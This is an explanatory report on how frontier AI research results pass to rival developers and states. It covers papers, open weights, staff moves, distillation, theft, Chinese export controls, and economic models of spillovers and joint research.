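# How transferring frontier AI research results to rival developers and states changes their capabilities and safety spending

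## What is transferred and which effects matter

A transfer of frontier AI research results occurs when knowledge about building or training the most capable AI systems of the time passes from one developer or state to another. The knowledge can be an algorithm, a training recipe, a method of preparing data, or the finding that a promising idea fails. Transfers can be deliberate, as when a company publishes a paper, incidental, as when an engineer takes her knowledge to a new job, or unauthorised, as in theft. Economists use a related term, spillover, for the benefit that one developer's research brings to others who did not pay for it.

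People disagree about how dangerous such transfers are. Part of the disagreement seems to come from grouping together things that behave quite differently, such as a research result and a finished model, or a rival that is catching up in general and one that has become good at breaking into computer networks.

### How a frontier model is made

Developers make a frontier model out of computing power ("compute"), data, algorithms and the work of skilled staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the work into stages. Developers first collect and clean a huge body of text, images and other material. They then pre-train the model, which is a network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. As the model processes the material, a training algorithm changes the weights to reduce its mistakes. Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands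 of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, developers refine the model with worked examples and with rewards for good answers. Finally, they build it into a product with a chat window, filters and tools.

Frontier AI development is expensive. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for research and training. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent $314 million in total over the first nine months of that year.

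AI developers spend only a small part of their research compute on training the models that customers end up using. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent roughly 10% of its $5 billion research compute budget for 2024 on the final training runs of released models. The share was about 23% for MiniMax and about 12% for Z.ai, both Chinese developers. The rest of the money went to experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never released.

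Research results are valuable because most of the money goes to finding out what to do, and a rival who hears the answer can skip part of the search. Negative findings also help rivals. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. A rival who knows which ones disappoint can avoid paying for the large-scale tests. How much rivals save is less clear. A company that learned freely from the frontier should devote a larger share of its compute to final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

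One positive result comes from Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026. Its designers changed two parts of the network so that information persists better from layer to layer. Moonshot says these changes make the model about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning extra compute and data into capability, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. Another developer that got the same two changes working in its own models would gain some of that efficiency without paying for the discovery.

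### Results, models, access and chips

A finished model is a file of weights. Anyone who has the file can run and modify the model, and anyone can download an open-weight model. But the file contains the result of training, not the instructions for it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases and found the full data recipe in none of them. So a company that downloads one has a capable model today but may be only slightly better at building the next one.

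Access through a service gives a customer less than that. The customer sends questions over the internet and gets answers back, while the developer keeps the weights and can close the account. Chinese regulators make a legal distinction between the two. According to Inc. Russia, the export registration they introduced on 16 October 2026 covers open-weight models but not models that users can reach only through an API (the interface that lets one program call another). Some capability can still be transferred through an API, because a customer can record a model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them. This is called distillation, and how much of the followers' progress it explains is in dispute.

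Training and running a model also take chips, which a research paper cannot supply. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the set-up that Mozilla lists for running the model has 64 or more AI chips, more than most people who are free to download it can get. Developers who cannot buy enough chips sometimes rent them abroad. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, describes four Chinese engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases of hard drives, 15 to a case, because sending that much training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the trained model. Chips also differ from research results in that a chip serves one user at a time, while the sender of a research result still has it afterwards and cannot take it back from the recipient.

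### Effective compute, gaps and lags

Research results and chips can partly stand in for each other, and researchers use the notion of effective compute to put them on one scale. In Epoch AI's definition:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

The efficiency gain comes from better algorithms and data. A developer that doubles its efficiency on the same chips doubles its effective compute, so it reaches capabilities that would otherwise have required twice the training compute.

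Suppose a leader, the developer with the more advanced AI, has 10 units of compute and an efficiency of 2, while a follower has 1 unit and an efficiency of 1. Their effective compute, which is compute multiplied by efficiency, is 20 and 1. If the follower learns all the leader's methods, its effective compute rises to 2 and the leader's advantage falls from twentyfold to tenfold. Copying methods cannot reduce the advantage further, because the rest comes entirely from the leader's additional chips.

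In practice, some results are worth more to a developer with more compute. Epoch AI cites experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in a tiny training run and by a factor of 26 in a run thirty times larger. A follower also has to understand a result and get it working in its own systems, an ability economists call absorptive capacity. Still, developers have plenty to pass on in principle. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that techniques particular to one developer can change the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of up to 61, although it attributes most of the advance at the frontier to growth in compute.

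The capability gap between a leader and a follower is the difference in their capabilities at one moment, and the calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Epoch AI estimates that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the best closed ones on its general capability index, equivalent to a lag of four months. When the pace of progress changes, the gap can change even if the lag does not. If a leader gains 2 points a month, a gap of 8 points is a lag of four months. If both sides then speed up to 4 points a month and the follower stays four months behind, the gap doubles to 16 points.

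The time a developer needs to catch up can differ from its current lag. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) put Kimi K3 about five months behind the frontier at its launch. But by extending the trend lines, scaling01 expected Chinese developers to take until March 2027 to match Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, which is a gap of eleven months.

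In December 2026 the leaders are American companies, above all Anthropic and OpenAI. The main followers are the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, MiniMax and Xiaomi, most of which release open weights. China has roughly a sixteenth of the AI computing power of the United States, according to 80,000 Hours. The engineer Sebastian Raschka tracks both groups on a fixed index, and HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* gives his scores for 3 December: 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 337 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model. An earlier Anthropic model had matched Kimi's score 93 days before that date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights, and it has grown only because no better open model has come out since.

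The ranking also depends on the test. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that in October Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a different index. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that developers with more compute also copy from those with less, especially when those with less publish their models.

### Three questions about a transfer

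When a research result reaches a rival, there are three things to ask, in this order:

1. Does the recipient get better at AI research?
2. Do dangerous capabilities get cheaper for it?
3. Do the recipient and the sender then spend more or less on safety?

General research capacity is a developer's ability to make AI progress of any kind, given its staff, compute and knowledge. Moonshot has a lot of it for a company of roughly 300 people that is short of chips. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that Dylan Patel, founder of the hardware analysis firm SemiAnalysis, thinks a very talented team and strong research on training methods, network design and data make up for much of the shortage. A developer can also use its research capacity to gain more. scaling01 ranks Kimi K3 among the best models at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips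 run fast, and with faster code Moonshot's next experiments need less chip time.

A specific dangerous capability is an ability that could cause serious harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers gave models a known software vulnerability and measured how often the models could develop it into a complete working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

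Safety spending is the money, staff time and compute a developer uses, and the delay it accepts, to reduce the risk from its systems. For example, in October Moonshot prepared a separate version of Kimi K3.1 Pro for open release, without the cybersecurity training data, after noticing that the model was getting much better at finding vulnerabilities as training went on. kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that in the company's own hacking test the original scored 90.5%, the version without the data 81.0%, and the older Kimi K3 33.3%. The extra version took work and achieved a fairly modest reduction. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing delays American developers by about a month relative to Chinese ones, but offers no data for the figure.

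The three questions can have different answers. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 100 units of effective compute, and that a follower has 60 units and a leader 600. If someone publishes a method that doubles everyone's efficiency, the follower will have 120 units and the leader 1,200. The follower can now build the dangerous capability, even though the leader still has ten times as much effective compute. Epoch AI raises the same worry about much smaller actors, warning that novices might be able to train a model that helps with bioweapons soon after the leaders first can, if efficiency improves fast enough and the methods are easy to copy.

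Conversely, a developer can evidently make broad progress and still be well behind in one dangerous skill, at least for a while. The day after its launch, Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on a popular index of everyday usefulness, according to scaling01, but its score for developing attacks was less than half the American average.

Safety spending is harder to predict, partly because the leader and the recipient each decide how much to spend. A leader who sees a rival close behind may cut testing to stay ahead. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that after Kimi K3 came out, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation. The recipient may end up with a model dangerous enough to need precautions it never had to consider before, roughly as Moonshot did that October. Even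 transferring a safety method has no obvious effect. A developer that learns a cheaper way to stop its models from helping with attacks could keep its plans as they are and run less risk. It could also release a more powerful model sooner because the method makes that seem safe enough, and end up running about as much risk as before, which economists call risk compensation.

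## The routes by which research results reach rivals

What a rival can do with a research result depends a lot on how it got the result. There are at least seven routes: published papers, open-weight releases, staff who change employers, reconstruction after a public release, training on another developer's model outputs, theft, and deliberate sharing. A rival can use several at once, so it is often hard to tell which one helped it catch up.

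### Papers and open weights

A published paper gives every reader a method and some evidence that it works. It usually leaves out the training data, much of the code and failed attempts. The developer decides whether to publish, but once it does, nobody can stop the method from spreading. Readers still have to get the method working in their own systems.

A developer's closest competitors sometimes know a result before it is published. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which tell a developer how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more training data. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders say that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew these laws before the paper came out. The paper therefore probably helped developers further behind more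 than it helped DeepMind's main rivals.

An open-weight release reveals a model's weights and architecture, and a rival can start studying both the same day. The training data and code stay private, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out. Buck and Anders, who are asking what safety researchers need to know, think outsiders can still learn a lot about training from open models and that the undisclosed data mixes matter little. A company trying to build a competing model may care much more about the data.

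The developer decides when to release a model and can attach a licence. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that open weights do not always come with unrestricted rights to modify and redistribute the model. But a licence on the weights does little to stop a competitor from studying the model's structure and building something similar.

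Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so on this route knowledge also flows from China to the United States. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies accept lower revenue in return for trust and worldwide adoption, and they want other developers to build on their work. American developers evidently do. In September 2026, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that US developers have themselves disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models (The National Law Review, *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*, 2026). The ministry is a party to a dispute about distillation, so its statement is weak evidence that the distillation is extensive. The borrowing could still matter a good deal, because some efficiency methods save more at larger scale, and an American company with many more chips might gain more from such a method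 than the Chinese company that invented it.

### Staff and reconstruction

An engineer who changes employer takes along much of what papers omit, such as which experiments failed, how to keep a large training run from going wrong, and what former colleagues plan to try next. The engineer cannot legally take the former employer's code, data or chips.

There is little hard evidence on how much a move like this transfers. Buck and Anders offer the closest thing to an estimate. Buck, a researcher outside the AI companies, asked how far into the future an outsider would have to see for that to be as useful as a job inside one of them. Buck's median guess is 2.5 months, and company staff gave Buck similar answers. Buck thinks a technical employee probably has more than half of the information that the chief executive has and a well-connected outsider lacks. Companies restrict some of the rest to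 certain staff.

The 2.5 months is a guess about information that helps make AI go well, and Buck considers algorithms the least important part of that. Knowledge that helps a rival train a better model could be worth more or less. Buck is also unusually well informed already, because friends at several companies pass on gossip about the others and researchers occasionally volunteer what seem to be important trade secrets. A follower without such contacts would presumably learn more from a new hire. 2.5 months of foresight also becomes more valuable as research speeds up, because more happens in that time.

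Employers can limit what each person knows, and states can sometimes block the purchase of a whole team. In December 2025 Meta signed a deal to buy Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore and that builds AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). The deal fell through after Chinese authorities reviewed it, and ChinaTalk interprets part of China's new export rules as a way to stop similar deals.

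Rivals can reconstruct a result without contact with the leader. When a company releases a product with a new ability, rivals learn that the ability is possible and can look for a way to reproduce it. They have to supply the method, staff and chips themselves. The leader can prevent this only by delaying the release or revealing less in the product.

A leading developer's head start is the time it keeps the work private plus the time rivals then need to catch up. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. By Buck and Anders' count, it later kept o1 secret for ten months, until September 2024. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about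 the method. If so, even a leader can be wrong about which of its results are still secret.

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released o1. R1 looks like a quick reconstruction of o1, but DeepSeek may also have used data from OpenAI's models. Microsoft and OpenAI investigated whether DeepSeek had improperly taken large amounts of this data to create R1, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

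Competition has since pushed developers to release models soon after training and testing them, which gives rivals clues earlier. Buck and Anders expect longer delays before release if one company pulls clearly ahead because AI is speeding up its research, since it could use its best models internally and sell something weaker. They also think outsiders learn less from finished products, such as coding agents, than from direct access to the underlying model.

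### Training on a rival's outputs

In distillation, a developer asks a stronger "teacher" model questions and trains a "student" model on the answers. The student gains some of the teacher's skill in the areas the questions covered. The developer does not need the teacher's source code or weights, as Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* explains, and the answers do not reveal how the teacher was trained. Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

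Some model outputs are more like research results than others, because they save the developer that obtains them part of the work of designing its own training. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Developers can also use a rival's model to write tens of thousands of practice tasks.

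On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service. According to Anthropic, MiniMax made over 13 million of these, aimed at coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot made over 3.4 million, on coding, data analysis, images and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek, the best known of the three in the West, made just over 150,000, or about 1% of the total. Distillation can begin soon after a model is released. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was collecting answers, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

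Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had sent the House of Representatives' committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' capabilities with increasingly sophisticated methods (Taipei Times, 2026). By September, Anthropic had counted further attempts by seven China-based laboratories.

In April, Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. They wanted to detect the attempts and identify who was behind them, and were sharing information much as cybersecurity companies do about attackers. But they were unsure how much competition law let them share, and people familiar with the matter said the companies wanted clearer guidance from the government.

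The US government sided with the companies, at first without penalties. On 22 April a House committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of entities responsible for such copying and authorise sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, 2026). The next day White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged in a memo that foreign organisations, most of them in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale (PBS, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, 2026). Kratsios told federal departments to share intelligence with developers and help them strengthen their defences. The government announced no sanctions with the memo (The Next Web, 2026). In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for covert distillation that amounts to theft of intellectual property.

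The FBI, the National Security Agency and the US government's cybersecurity agency made the strongest American claim in a joint advisory on 8 September. They called distillation "the critical core" of the Chinese companies' development work, according to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*. They also said the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

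China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless. Its spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. The ministry promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. A centre at Fudan University (2026) sees the American campaign as a sign of unease about China's progress, especially its open models.

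The ministry is right that the technique is standard. Anthropic itself calls distillation "widely used and legitimate" and says that frontier developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. It objects to distillation without permission. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing systems on Claude's answers without its agreement, OpenAI has similar terms with some exceptions, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials moved towards this distinction, telling American counterparts that they were open to acting where the conduct was intellectual-property theft, but they made no concrete commitments.

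In an investigation published by The Straits Times in November as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It concluded that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 Chinese and English training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI models to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through manufacturing, but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

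The Chinese researchers' descriptions of their own work are stronger evidence that distillation is common than the accusations are. They are much weaker evidence of how far distillation explains China's progress, because several of the examples concern small models and narrow skills, and a published university experiment is very different from a covert campaign by a frontier developer. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In April the three American companies had not yet produced evidence of how much Chinese developers depend on distillation.

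Counting exchanges does not measure how much a developer learns from another model's answers either. The Shanghai team built a useful training set from a few thousand answers, so a developer that makes 150,000 well-chosen requests might learn more than one that makes millions of poor ones. Measuring the gain would require training the same model with and without the borrowed answers and comparing the results.

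The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. If they are right, a follower could use distillation to stay close behind the leader without getting much better at research. Bessent went further in September, saying that Chinese developers "can never get ahead of us" by distillation. His conclusion depends on their doing little else, which is disputed.

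The company that runs the teacher model is best placed to limit distillation, since it can close accounts and restrict who may open one. It cannot stop distillation completely while it sells useful answers to the public. A government can restrict access further. Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that in June the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, but the restrictions were later lifted. Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of their answers begins.

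### Theft and deliberate sharing

Breaking into a company's computers can yield much more than unauthorised distillation, which American officials often describe as theft. A thief who copies source code and internal documents may get the training recipe, which is in neither a model's answers nor its weights. Copying the files may take hours, but using them can take far longer because the thief still needs enough chips and people who understand the code.

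Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in September that hackers are increasingly targeting AI companies' models and source code. It is harder to know how many attempts succeed, because competent thieves leave few traces and victims may prefer to keep quiet. The developer's own security is the main barrier, and courts can do little to recover a copy once it is in another country.

A sender that shares results deliberately can include what the other routes tend to lose, such as data, code and failed experiments, and can send engineers to explain them. It can also hold things back or ask for something in return, such as restraint. Either side can stop the transfer, and so can a government with the power to license exports. China's commerce ministry has promised easier technology exports to fellow members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for training and technology sharing, according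 to its answers in *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Direct competitors have less reason to share. The American companies exchange information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum to help block distillation by Chinese developers, and they are cautious even there.

### What developers and states now withhold

Anthropic had to decide how much outsiders could learn about its progress. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it let METR, a non-profit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models, study its internal records and interview about 15 staff. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true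 figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

METR saw much of what a rival would want to know about Anthropic. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the material, which included the history of Anthropic's gains in algorithmic efficiency, its training compute by area and the test scores of unreleased models. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to describe its level of access, to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether its findings depended on the redactions.

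Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish said that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worried METR. Because the commercial and safety reasons both favour secrecy, an outsider cannot tell how much the safety argument counted. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that the public has to trust METR's judgement more than would be ideal. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions and suggested that Congress subpoena the full report.

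The public version probably still helps rivals a little. They now know that heavy use of AI in research seems to have roughly doubled a competitor's pace, and that METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident. A follower that had doubts about investing in the same approach now has fewer, as it would after seeing a new product.

China is trying to control transfers by law. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports, as part of a draft that covers 40 technologies in all. A developer would need a licence to export either the weights or the private know-how behind a large model, including its source code, its design and its methods for efficient training. The rule would apply to any model that meets one of three conditions:

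- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or training efficiency

As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first compute threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. But four, including Kimi K3, had passed 2 trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects more to do so.

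The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse, such as groups using AI to write malicious code and attack critical infrastructure. ChinaTalk's analysts think the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), points out that the draft targets industries where China has a growing edge.

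A large exemption in the draft covers technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, as the ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, and new open-source exports would get automatic licences. The exemption is partly practical, since no licensing office can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. It also gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, as ChinaTalk notes. Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, but that has not stopped open releases. Chinese state media said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed theirs.

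The controls would probably have the most effect on what developers of open models already keep private, such as training code and data methods. They would also make it harder to sell that knowledge abroad or to transfer it when a company's ownership moves abroad. They would barely affect distillation, because the ministry does not count answers sent to foreign customers over an API as exports of the model. An American developer could keep training its models on the answers of Chinese ones, which is consistent with the ministry's view that distillation is normal practice.

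## Economic models of catching up on other people's research

Economists were studying how companies learn from each other's research long before large language models existed. Their models cover how much of a result a rival can use once it has it, and whether the rival then does more or less research of its own. A model from November 2026 applies similar ideas to the question of how long a follower in AI would need to catch up with a leader that stopped.

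Most of the data behind the older models come from American companies between 1975 and 2001. The figures probably don't apply to AI, but the mechanisms may.

### Learning from others takes research

*Innovation and Learning* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1989) argued that a company that does research also gets better at understanding other people's, so spillovers may encourage it to do more. Economists had previously treated a research finding as free for anyone to use once it was out. Under that assumption, spillovers can only discourage research, because a company pays the whole cost of a discovery and shares the benefit with its rivals.

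In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a company's ability to recognize that an outside finding matters, understand it and put it to commercial use. They based the idea partly on the psychology of learning, since people learn new things by connecting them to what they already know. For example, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than beginners did. Absorptive capacity also depends on how well knowledge moves between people in the company, because an employee who reads all the papers is not much use if no one else there can follow the explanation.

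Put roughly, their model is:

new knowledge = own research + absorptive capacity × (rivals' spillovers + other outside knowledge)

The other outside knowledge comes from places like universities and government laboratories. A company's own research adds to its knowledge directly and also increases its absorptive capacity, the share of outside knowledge it can absorb. Suppose there are 100 units of useful knowledge outside the company. A company with 10 units of its own research can absorb 20% of it, and ends up with 10 + 20 = 30 units. If it doubles its own research to 20 units and can then absorb 40%, it ends up with 20 + 40 = 60 units, a gain of 30 from 10 extra units of research.

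More spillovers therefore give a company a reason to do more research, because it has more to gain from being able to learn, but also a reason to do less, because rivals take more of what it discovers. Cohen and Levinthal expect the first effect to be larger when learning is hard and when a rival's progress does little damage to the company's own profits. Learning is harder when a field is complex, moves fast and builds on its own earlier results, and when much of the knowledge is not written down. This seems to describe frontier AI. But frontier developers compete directly for the same customers, so a rival's progress hurts them a lot, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

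Cohen and Levinthal tested the model on 1,719 business units of 318 American firms, using research spending as a share of sales from 1975 to 1977. They measured spillovers with a survey in which research managers rated how well patents, secrecy, a head start and other methods protected new products and processes, and they took weak protection to mean large spillovers. As the model predicts, better protection raised research spending more in industries that relied mainly on applied science than in those that relied on basic science, where outside knowledge is harder to use.

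Cohen and Levinthal also analyzed four industries separately. In chemicals and electrical equipment, companies spent more on research where spillovers were larger, although the result just missed statistical significance in one version of the analysis. They found no such effect in food processing and machinery. They did not regard this as a direct test of their model, and the spillover measure depends on managers' opinions. The results are decent evidence that spillovers don't always reduce research spending, but fairly weak evidence about when spillovers increase it.

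If the model is right, a leaked training method helps a company like Moonshot, which has a strong research team, much more than it helps a start-up that has never trained a large model. A weak recipient may not even recognise a valuable result, because doing so takes some expertise. Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, apply the same reasoning to countries, arguing that those near the frontier benefit from new knowledge while those with little absorptive capacity fall further behind. Publication by a leading AI developer could then help its closest followers catch up and leave everyone else further behind them.

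Cohen and Levinthal also expect an innovation to spread faster when it is built into a machine than when users need expertise to apply it. If so, open-weight models should spread faster than the methods used to train them.

Transfers use up resources even when the sender wants them to succeed. Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, studied companies moving manufacturing know-how between plants in different countries. He measured the difficulty of a transfer by its cost, which he defined as the value of all the resources needed to make it work. In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, Teece (1977) used data on twenty projects to set up factories abroad with American technology and found that finishing sooner cost more. The cost of hurrying was proportionally higher when nobody had yet used the technology commercially.

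A follower trying to copy an AI leader's newest method is in much the same position, because it is in a hurry and the method is new. But a factory needs buildings and machinery as well as know-how, so Teece's projects provide little evidence of how large the cost would be in AI.

### Two firms that learn from each other

Absorptive capacity is about what the recipient can use. The company that makes the discovery also has to decide how much research to do when it knows that some of the benefit will go to a rival. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, built what is probably the simplest useful model of this decision. Two identical firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. Research lowers production costs:

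unit cost of firm i = A − xᵢ − βxⱼ

Here A is the cost of making one unit without any research, xᵢ is the firm's own research and xⱼ is its rival's. The spillover β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.3, a rival's research that cuts the rival's unit cost by $10 also cuts the firm's by $3. A firm's total production cost is its unit cost times its output, qᵢ. The firm also pays γxᵢ²/2 for its research, so each further saving costs more than the one before.

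Now suppose one firm does a little more research. Its own cost falls, but so does its rival's. The rival produces more, which pushes down the price for both of them. Once both firms have adjusted, each one's output is:

qᵢ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)xᵢ + (2β − 1)xⱼ] / 3b

Here, a is the price at which nobody buys, and b is how fast the price falls as the firms produce more. The factor (2 − β) measures how much a firm's own research increases its sales. It is close to 2 when almost nothing leaks and close to 1 when almost everything does, so a large spillover weakens the incentive to invest.

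The factor (2β − 1) measures how a firm's research affects its rival. The factor is negative when β is below 0.5, because the rival then loses more from facing a lower-cost competitor than it gains from the leaked knowledge. The rival gains overall when β is above 0.5.

A firm that acts alone ignores this effect on its rival. Two firms that set their research budgets together take it into account, even if they go on competing for customers. With a small spillover they agree to do less research, since each firm's research mostly hurts the other. With a large spillover they agree to do more. The research done by each firm is:

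- acting separately: x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]
- deciding jointly: x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The two are equal when β is 0.5. The table gives results for an arbitrary example in which a − A is 100, b is 1 and γ is 2.

| Spillover (β) | Research per firm, separately | Research per firm, jointly | Fall in unit cost, separately | Fall in unit cost, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
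| 0.1 | 27.5 | 14.1 | 30.2 | 15.5 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.9 | 15.9 | 35.3 | 30.2 | 67.0 |

When β rises from 0.1 to 0.9, firms that act separately cut their research by about 42%, but their costs fall by exactly as much as before because each now gets nearly all the benefit of the other's work. So even if leaks lead AI developers to spend less on research, AI progress won't necessarily slow down. That depends on how much of the lost research would have duplicated a rival's work.

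In a 1990 correction to the paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin suggest that general, early-stage research leaks more (has a higher β) than development work on a specific product. A better way to train any large model would presumably leak more than a fix for one company's chatbot, and so be a better candidate for joint research. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin also expect β to be higher between partners than between firms that don't cooperate, reaching 1 if the partners merge their laboratories and communicate perfectly.

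The model leaves out a lot that matters in AI. The firms choose research only once, and a firm gets its share of the rival's research however little it does itself, so absorptive capacity plays no role. The firms are also identical, though *R&D and Production Behavior of Asymmetric Duopoly Subject to Knowledge Spillovers* (Lukatch and Plasmans, 2000) extends the model to firms of different sizes, which is closer to a leader and a follower. A leader that is well ahead would learn less from joint research than its partner would, so it would probably want something else in return.

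### Knowledge gained and sales lost

A rival's research can help a company by giving it ideas and hurt it by taking its customers. Economists can't tell how large each effect is from the net effect alone. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, found a way to separate the two.

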